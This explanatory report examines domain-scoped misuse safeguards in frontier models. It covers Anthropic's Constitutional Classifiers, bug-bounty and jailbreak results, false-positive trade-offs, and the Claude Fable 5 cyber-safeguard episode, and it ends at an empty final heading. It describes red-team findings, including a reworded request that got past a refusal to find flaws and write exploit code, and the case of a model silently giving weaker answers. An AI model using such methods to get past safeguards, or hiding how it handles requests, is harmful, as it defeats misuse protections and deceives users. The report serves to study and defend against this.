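# Domain-Scoped Safeguards and General Robustness in Frontier AI Models

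## What domain-scoped safeguards are and what it means for them to generalise

A domain-scoped safeguard is a protection that an AI developer builds against misuse in named subject areas and does not expect to work outside them. Each area is a harm domain, meaning a subject in which a model could help someone cause damage, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Large developers keep short lists of the harm domains that worry them most and put far more work into testing and protecting their models there than elsewhere.

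The lists overlap heavily. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, names three primary domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that improve themselves or carry out AI research on their own. A domain list usually determines which capabilities trigger added protections. Forum members test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in a listed domain, such as the ability to give substantial help with a CBRN weapon. If it has, the developer must add protections and assess the remaining risk. Subjects not on the list have no threshold, so a model's capabilities in them don't trigger this process.

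The contrasting aim is general robustness, which means resistance to misuse in any harm domain and against any attack. The typical attack is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. A developer that hardens a model against jailbreaks in two or three domains may also harden it in others, or may leave it as vulnerable there as before. The outcome depends a good deal on which layer of protection the developer strengthened.

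### The layers around a deployed model

Every technique for preventing misuse has limits, so developers combine several, a strategy that the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. Some safeguards apply to everything a model does, while others apply only to chosen subjects.

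Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Both are scoped almost by definition, because somebody has to choose what to remove, though the choice need not follow the list of catastrophic domains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, describes filters that reduce personal information and sexual material involving minors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filtering is limited, because much scientific knowledge is dual use (it has both harmful and legitimate uses) and a model can piece together a dangerous ability from material that looked harmless.

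Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It has the broadest coverage of any safeguard because the same trained model answers every question, but its examples can still cluster in a few subjects. OpenAI built its biology training for GPT-5.6 around scenarios covering dangerous agents and high-risk laboratory work. It also tested the model without outside safeguards on eight kinds of content outside its catastrophic-risk domains, including extremism, self-harm and non-violent crime. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, OpenAI found that the flagship version stayed within policy more than 93% of the time in seven of the eight, and 71% of the time for gore. Subjects outside the catastrophic-risk domains therefore have a defence, but they lack the extra safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on monitors for Google's Gemini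 models, describes this sort of training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

Those extra layers are mostly safeguard classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that read a user's inputs, the model's outputs or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and block what they classify as harmful. Domain scoping is clearest in these classifiers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast topical classifier to flag content related to cybersecurity or to biology and chemistry. Flagged content goes to a slower reasoning model, which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk classes. Content that the topical classifier doesn't flag never reaches the reasoning model.

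When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described its safeguards as "narrowly focused" on CBRN weapons and said they did not aim to address unrelated issues or stop every jailbreak within that domain. They targeted universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that work on a wide range of harmful requests, within one domain or across several. Each study sets its own threshold for how wide that range must be. The safeguards also did not aim to block commonly available single facts, although Anthropic noted that the classifiers might incidentally block some.

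Account monitoring looks for patterns across a user's conversations that no single message would reveal. Developers can apply it to any subject, because usage policies cover all use of a service, and a company can ban a fraudster without a fraud classifier. In practice, the automatic triggers for review may be scoped to particular domains. OpenAI describes risk thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber activity that send an account to deeper review, after which the company can restrict, suspend or ban it.

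Finally, developers restrict who can use which version of a model. OpenAI runs separate programmes for vetted life-science organisations and for security professionals, who receive some of the dual-use help that its monitors block for everyone else. Anthropic manually vets some users and exempts them from its classifiers' restrictions. These arrangements closely follow the domain list, because a developer has little extra access to offer trusted users in domains it hasn't restricted.

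Some new monitors are not domain-scoped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company checks all of the model's tool use outside the company for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. This monitoring covers every subject, but it targets misconduct by the model, not users who openly ask for something harmful.

### Why developers scope

The most obvious reason to focus safeguards on particular domains is the severity of the possible harm. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid could do far more damage than a forged invoice, so a developer with limited staff will want to start with those risks. Developers also consider uplift, which is how much more a model helps a person cause harm than the tools they already have. A model that repeats what any search engine would show provides little uplift, even if the subject is unpleasant.

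False positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, are probably the strongest practical reason to limit safeguards to particular domains. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers report that an improved version of the company's classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. If a developer ran ten such classifiers for ten domains, and each blocked different requests at that rate, refusals would rise to one in 200. Assuming the same rate for every domain is generous, because some domains have more harmless uses than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that categories with fewer benign uses may be easier to defend without hurting legitimate users. Requests for help weaponising a virus, for example, are much less likely to be innocent than requests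 for a persuasive letter.

Even within biology, reducing wrongful refusals can come with less safe answers to dangerous requests. On OpenAI's test of harmless questions about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about three in ten. The flagship GPT-5.6 model refused about one in a hundred, but it answered the most severe requests safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 96.1% for GPT-5.4. Better training can improve both figures, but a developer has to repeat that work for every domain it adds. In cybersecurity, OpenAI accepted more inconvenience for users. Its GPT-5.6 safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

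Computing cost also encourages developers to limit safeguards to a few subjects, though less than it once did. A classifier that reads text has to run alongside the main model, which adds delay and expense. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in computing cost compared with an earlier design, partly from using linear probes, small detectors that read activations the main model has already produced. Savings of this size let a developer monitor more subjects.

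The remaining obstacle is knowing what to block. A layperson cannot tell routine laboratory advice from the one step a would-be attacker is missing. OpenAI convened 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists, for two days to help define the threats it expects from more capable models. A virologist has no special insight into attacks on industrial control systems or how fraudsters choose their victims, so each new domain needs its own specialists, test questions and rules about borderline cases.

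### Three questions inside "does it generalise?"

Suppose a developer has built a safeguard for human pathogens. It consists of refusal training on examples about diseases that affect people, plus a two-stage classifier whose taxonomy lists only those diseases. Someone then asks the model about a fungal disease of wheat. Saying that the safeguard generalises could mean several things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

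Generalising could mean that the safeguard holds against new attacks in the same domain. The subject is still human disease, but the attacker disguises the request in a way the developer never saw during training. Developers test this by holding some attacks back from training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. A good result on such a test is valuable, but it doesn't show that the safeguard works for requests about wheat disease unless the test set includes them.

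Generalising could also mean that protection extends to adjacent domains, which are close to a listed domain in knowledge or method but fall outside the safeguard's stated scope. Crop disease is adjacent to human disease because the two fields share laboratory techniques and much of their vocabulary, though the organisms differ. In an adjacent domain, the layers may well produce different results. The topical classifier might flag the wheat question because it resembles microbiology, but the second stage would then find no matching entry in its taxonomy and let the answer through. The trained model, however, might refuse because the question resembles ones it has learned to refuse.

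That refusal is a useful extension of the safeguard if the person wants to destroy a harvest, but a false positive if the person is a plant breeder who wants to know why a variety has lost its resistance. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks might stop legitimate work, including some that "does not appear directly related to cybersecurity". A rise in refusals could reflect useful protection, false positives or both, so any measurement of spread to an adjacent domain needs both the share of harmful requests that the safeguard stops and the share of harmless ones that it lets through.

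In the most ambitious sense, safeguards generalise if they also protect against misuse in domains that are on no list. If the wheat question were instead a request to write messages for a romance scam, the pathogen classifier would have nothing to detect, and improving it would not help. Only the layers that act on every request could offer protection, so generalisation would depend on whether refusal training on pathogens had also made the model better at declining to help with fraud. Greater capability alone does not seem to produce this effect. Using results from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks across a range of harmful requests. It found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that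 the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

### Three kinds of gap

If the model gives a saboteur useful help with the wheat disease, the failure could have any of three causes inside the company, each requiring a different fix. An outside observer would see the same failure in each case.

| Gap | How it arises in the crop example | What would close it |
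|---|---|---|
| A subject left off the list | The list names human disease, and nobody has assessed threats to agriculture | A fresh threat assessment, then a new entry |
| A badly drawn border inside a listed subject | The list names biological weapons, but the classifier's taxonomy covers only organisms that infect people | A wider taxonomy and new training examples |
| A listed subject with a weak defence | The taxonomy includes crop diseases, but the classifier misses many harmful requests about them | More data, testing and computing power for the existing safeguard |

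There is public evidence for all three. The UK AI Security Institute reports that some safeguard components counteract only one category of malicious request and leave others "much more accessible". An attacker would see this pattern if a category had been left off the list. The institute also found uneven coverage within single categories, where models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Such answers suggest that the category's border is misplaced, but a tester without access to the developer's taxonomy cannot rule out that the classifier missed the request.

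Weak safeguards in a listed domain are easier to document, because developers publish figures for those domains. On OpenAI's difficult test sets, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, though the test sets differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The UK institute also found universal jailbreaks against the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing that OpenAI reported, often within hours. Cybersecurity was a listed domain throughout, so adding more domains to the list would not have helped.

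### The case for scoping and the case for general robustness

The argument for scoping starts from the finding that safeguards are more robust where developers put in more effort. A developer that spreads its limited effort evenly over every conceivable harm may end up with no defence strong enough to stop a determined attacker where it matters most. Concentrating effort has produced results. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Outsiders can also check whether a narrow safeguard works, since everyone knows which requests it should stop, and it doesn't obstruct legitimate users such as plant breeders and novelists. On this view, harms outside the scope are real but mostly smaller and easier to recover from, and refusal training, account bans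 and ordinary law enforcement can deal with them tolerably well.

Advocates of general robustness can reply that a list of domains depends on the developer predicting which harms will matter, and that the tests behind it often miss unexpected ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmarks and evaluations fail to capture risks from the use of AI in new domains and for novel tasks, so a developer is also likely not to have tested for a harm it left off the list. Attackers can target unlisted harms too, and the UK institute has often found jailbreaks much easier to develop outside biological misuse. Knowledge from one domain can also be applied in another, as the wheat example shows. A model that had learned to recognise harm in general would offer some protection against a new threat before anyone had convened experts, written a taxonomy or trained a classifier.

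## Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented domain-scoped safeguard. Anthropic trains them to detect help with weapons of mass destruction and to let other requests through, including plainly harmful ones. It builds each classifier from a "constitution", a set of written rules on permitted and restricted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and most of the public evidence about it comes from that paper and its 2026 successor.

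### From written rules to a working filter

The researchers begin with two lists in plain English. In the chemical-weapons version printed in the paper, the restricted list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering chemicals subject to the strictest international controls, and evading those controls. The permitted list is longer and includes school chemistry, cooking, water treatment and everyday tasks such as writing a film review. It also has a group of topics headed "harmful non-chemistry", including ransomware, counterfeit money, attacks on power grids and school shootings, all of which the training data labels harmless.

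Anthropic then turns the lists into examples using a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse. The model writes questions for every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers filter out accidental refusals and expand the set by translating the remaining examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless conversations from contractors.

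With this material they train two classifiers, each of which is itself a language model. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. An early estimate matters because the system cannot take back text that the user has already seen. During training, the output classifier's prediction at each token is a weighted average:

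prediction = (1 − ω) × (score at this token) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Training on the highest score so far matches real use, where a single score above the threshold stops the answer, but relying on it from the start can make training unstable.

The researchers then choose the combination of blocking thresholds that catches the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit is half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier cut off harmful answers too late in 1.17% of cases.

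The narrow definition of harm seems to make the classifiers more effective. Performance fell when Sharma and colleagues removed any one of three groups of permitted examples, including harmful examples unrelated to chemistry. It also fell when they started from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests instead of a raw pretrained model. They suggest that the earlier training leaves biases that conflict with the constitution, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful.

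The classifiers are also trained to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the hidden message is about. A coded request for help with counterfeiting might therefore trigger them, even though the same request in plain English should not.

### What a new domain requires

To cover another domain, Anthropic can keep the training method, the rewriting techniques and the pool of ordinary conversations. It needs new lists of permitted and restricted content because the borderline cases differ. For example, a chemistry classifier should allow questions about cleaning products, while a cyber classifier should allow routine debugging. Anthropic must then generate new examples, retrain, reset the thresholds and write new test questions. If one classifier is to cover both domains, some of the old labels must change too. Adding cyberattacks, as Anthropic later did, would mean moving ransomware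 and power-grid attacks from the permitted list to the restricted one.

Someone who knows what the rules should contain can rewrite them quickly. For nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is secret, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses) before the two organizations began developing safeguards. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators at a classification level that allowed sharing, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.

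On hundreds of synthetic prompts, the nuclear classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, too few to firmly rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

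### The 2025 trials

The best-known figures from the 2025 paper come from two different systems. Human attackers tested a prototype that covered CBRN weapons. The low refusal rate and low compute overhead are from a later version that covered only chemical weapons, which the researchers tested automatically.

For the prototype, Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they describe it as more than 3,000 hours. An automated grader compared each answer with what an unprotected model would have given.

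None of the 113 reports that participants submitted obtained at least half the unprotected model's detail on all ten questions. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five. A different set of ten might have produced a different result, because the questions varied in difficulty. At the half-detail standard, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it impractical as a product.

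The researchers compared the layers of defence on a sample of prompts from the bounty. An unprotected model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure partly because many participants had altered the original questions to try to get answers. Refusal training reduced this to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from the classifiers, which cover only listed domains. For other harms, this version of Claude would have had only the refusal training, which made little difference to these attacks.

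To test the chemical-weapons version, the researchers generated jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions, some using techniques they had kept out of training. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant.

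The classifiers blocked 3.4% of ordinary user questions about chemistry, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. That increase was roughly nine times the increase across all traffic. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written for people with graduate training. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the errors were partly due to the classifiers' limited ability in advanced chemistry.

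In February 2025 Anthropic opened a chemical-weapons demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions to answer in sequence. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them finished all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

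The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants received immediate feedback from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions to learn whether they were correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared. On the other hand, real attackers may have more than a week. The result therefore supports a claim about the effort required, since skilled people could break the system but needed days of work to do it.

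### A cheaper second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three changes. Testers had learned to exploit the fact that the older output classifier checked answers without the questions, so Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that checks question and answer together. To save compute, it then added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a linear probe on the main model's activations does this first screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system decides those cases by combining the probe's score with the larger classifier's score in nearly equal weights. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

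Anthropic paid attackers to test each design with eight CBRN questions. It counted a serious vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
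| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but this is measured against the 0.38% from the first paper. The drop is about a third when measured against the older design in the table, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

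The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the ranking implies. At the two-stage design's rate of discovery, the expected number of serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts is between one and two, so finding one does not indicate improvement. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the protected model between campaigns. After about 1,700 hours, no participant had found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage design either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

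### What the May 2025 safeguards covered

Anthropic first used the classifiers regularly with Claude Opus 4, as part of a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

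The standard refers to all four types of weapon, but a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was considering extending them to some of the others. Meanwhile, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons had the older defences, which Anthropic says included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. In a six-hour test around the time of the launch, the research organisation FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Opus 4 that concerned chemical weapons, which were on Anthropic's domain list but not yet covered by the new classifiers. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* described Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters as aimed at CBRN weapons in general.

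Anthropic's protections do not cover unrelated harms, narrow jailbreaks or single well-known facts. Anthropic also designed them around non-expert attackers, who it assumed would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges in its safeguards report that protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough, or where someone takes a route to a CBRN weapon that the company had not studied. It considered these cases less likely but was unsure.

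Even within the classifiers' scope, Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it planned to repair each one quickly. To test such repairs, the researchers took attacks from the first half of a red-teaming dataset, generated variations on them and retrained a classifier. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, but the retraining also raised false positives on advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

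### Evidence from outside the scope

None of the published evaluations measures how these classifiers respond to harmful requests unrelated to CBRN weapons. The bug bounties, automated jailbreak tests and public demonstration all used questions about these weapons, even when the jailbreaks were unfamiliar.

The closest evidence concerns biology outside the core threat. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran the classifiers on two public question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP, a proxy for hazardous weapons knowledge. Both leave out the most dangerous material. The classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer in 64.6% of cases for WMDP and 72.3% for the virology test. In an internal trial about planning an attack, they blocked everything. A classifier for biological weapons evidently also blocks much of the neighbouring biology. Anthropic presents this as evidence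 of coverage, but the figures do not separate useful protection from false positives.

The training suggests that the classifiers offer no protection on more distant subjects, such as fraud or extortion. The permitted list for chemical weapons includes phishing, Ponzi schemes and sextortion, so blocking them would count as an error. Anthropic could test this directly with little effort by running harmful requests from unlisted domains through the classifiers, in plain and in disguised wording, alongside harmless requests on the same subjects. The plain harmful requests would probably pass, and the classifiers might sometimes catch the disguised ones because they were trained against coded communication. Until someone publishes such a test, both expectations rest only on how Anthropic built the classifiers.

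### How false positives add up

If the classifiers protect only the domains they were built for, a developer could add a separate one for each new domain, but users would then have more harmless requests blocked. For illustration, suppose that each classifier blocks a share f of harmless requests and that their errors are independent. Together, n classifiers would then block 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of harmless requests.

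| Number of classifiers | f = 0.05% | f = 0.38% | f = 3.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 1.9% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 3.7% | 29.2% |

The lowest rate is the share of all traffic that the final version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused, counting every refusal as a mistake. The middle rate is how much the 2025 chemical-weapons version increased refusals, and the highest is that version's effect on ordinary chemistry questions.

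At the lowest rate, the chance of a wrongful block looks negligible for any single request, but it grows over a month. Someone who sends 600 harmless requests in that time has about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block with one classifier, and about a 95% chance with ten. Specialists would be wrongly blocked more often. At the highest rate, a toxicologist whose questions all fell close to three listed domains would have about one in ten blocked. Few people work near ten listed domains at once, so the bottom-right figure is an extreme case.

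Real errors are not independent. If several classifiers tend to block the same requests, the total false-positive rate will be smaller, though domains with more harmless uses would raise it. In the 2025 paper's one real comparison, Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules. The false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, compared with the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone. That is close to what four separate classifiers at 0.38% would produce (1.5%). The two sets of rules differed in other ways, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that the scope can be broadened without adding false positives.

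A developer could instead keep the total refusal rate at 0.05% and divide it among the domains. With ten classifiers, each could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 20,000. The developer would have to raise every threshold, and more harmful requests would get through in the domains it already covered, including biological weapons. The safeguards would also require more computation. If each domain had its own probe and each probe independently passed on a random 5.5% of traffic, ten probes would send about 43% of all traffic to a classifier that uses more computation.

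Better classifiers can offset some of this. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, CyberScoop quoted the company as saying it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since Opus 4. Improvement has continued, but slowly, which shows how much tuning a single domain needs. In August 2026, fifteen months after the classifiers for biological weapons went live, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update for the newer Claude Fable 5. The model had been passing some biology questions to a less capable model, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. The update reduced these handovers by about 85%.

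## Claude Fable 5: extending the classifiers to cyberattacks

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work in cybersecurity, so a classifier there often has to separate requests that look identical. Anthropic's largest attempt at this began on 9 June 2026, when it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for several harm domains, while Claude Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls, because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Whether those safeguards had failed depends on which requests they were meant to block.

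### Release, withdrawal and return

Both models belong to Anthropic's Mythos class, whose models are unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Since April, the company had offered an earlier Mythos-class model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and infrastructure providers. In the month before the June launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

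Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic feared that distilled copies would have much of Fable's ability without its protections. SC Media reported that the classifiers worked in two stages, much like Anthropic's second-generation weapons classifiers. When the system flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

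Rerouting makes a false positive less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so a developer can flag more prompts. It also makes each flag less protective. CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8, though much less capable than the April model, would still give users impressive dual-use help with cybersecurity. The 5% figure was also an average, and rates varied widely between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused or rerouted their prompts.

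Anthropic set the scope of its safeguards differently in each domain. In biology it had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to weapons, but Fable handed over most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic no longer trusted the narrow selection, partly because the new model could do real laboratory planning and design work. It chose an overly broad safeguard so that it could release the model sooner. Another safeguard covered questions about building cutting-edge AI. At first Fable gave weaker answers to these without telling the user, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) criticised. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced this approach with a classifier like the others.

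Anthropic could switch each domain's safeguards on or off separately. Glasswing members got the model without the cyber safeguards, while a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. Anthropic evidently did not rely on one domain's classifier to protect another domain.

Before the launch, outside participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Amazon's researchers gave Fable software with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it identified a number of them when the researchers reworded the request. In one case it also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

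Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the events that followed, all within a day. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw it in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday, with no details of the threat. The letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5.30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

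The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with an added classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, as described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

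### Where the border runs

After the return, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its cyber classifiers are meant to stop, which divides cybersecurity into four categories. People who argued about the Amazon report in June did not have this account.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data off a victim's machines | Block all of it |
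| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to check its defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, surveying publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
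| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow, and treat a block as a probable false positive |

Anthropic sorts activities by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, but attackers gain far more from them. In the high-risk category, whether a task is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request is rarely enough to establish either.

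The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic believes are harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed, so that fewer dangerous ones get through by looking slightly safer than they are. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In a simplified model of the safety margin, every request has a true risk between 0 and 1, real danger begins at h, and the classifier blocks any request whose apparent risk is above t. The margin is h − t. If a jailbreak lowers the apparent risk of requests by d, then requests with a true risk of up to t + d get through, and these include dangerous ones only if d is greater than h − t. With h = 0.7 and t = 0.5, a jailbreak with d = 0.15 lets through requests with a true risk of up to 0.65, which is still below the danger line. Lowering t to 0.3 would double the margin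 to 0.4, but the classifier would then also block every undisguised request between 0.3 and 0.5.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets no further than this margin or slightly into ambiguous territory. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to perform one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic classed every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. However, real requests can't be ranked on a single scale, and one disguise may work much better for some tasks than for others. A jailbreak's success inside the margin therefore doesn't establish how far it could reach.

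The cyber classifiers also exclude some activities that overlap with cybersecurity, including fraud and scams, social engineering (manipulating people) without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, cheating in games and automated scraping of websites. For example, a deceptive email is prohibited use if it delivers malware, but falls outside the classifiers' scope if it only tricks the recipient into making a bank transfer. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it does not consider others harmful, but it does not specify which are which.

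### Why cyber is harder to fence than weapons of mass destruction

A wide safety margin around nuclear weapons blocks little legitimate use, because few requests on the subject are innocent. A similar margin around cyberattacks would block more, because programmers are among a model's heaviest users and looking for mistakes in code is part of their daily work.

Biology is in between. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so medicine and weapons work do overlap, but many ordinary questions are far from that overlap. Anthropic's August update could therefore exempt everyday health questions while handing over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Cybersecurity offers fewer easy exemptions, because the same file and the same flaw can matter both to someone repairing a program and to someone attacking it.

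The line between blocked and allowed cyber requests also moves when other companies release better models. Anthropic wants to block the discovery only of flaws that other widely available models would miss, so a flaw in the high-risk category in June may be in the low-risk one by September. A request to examine code doesn't show which kind of flaw the code contains, because nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone finds it.

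Cyberattackers have advantages that weapon builders lack. Many can expect to make money, which gives them a reason to keep trying. They can also run code and see within seconds whether it works, whereas someone following instructions for a chemical weapon needs materials, equipment and time, and risks discovery at each stage.

Finally, blocking too much can reduce security. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, argues in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026) that defenders need AI to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and that attackers can turn to foreign or openly downloadable models that US controls do not reach. Her argument is strongest for tasks that those models do equally well. If only a Mythos-class model can find a flaw, blocking does hinder attackers, at least until other developers catch up.

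### Did the safeguard fail?

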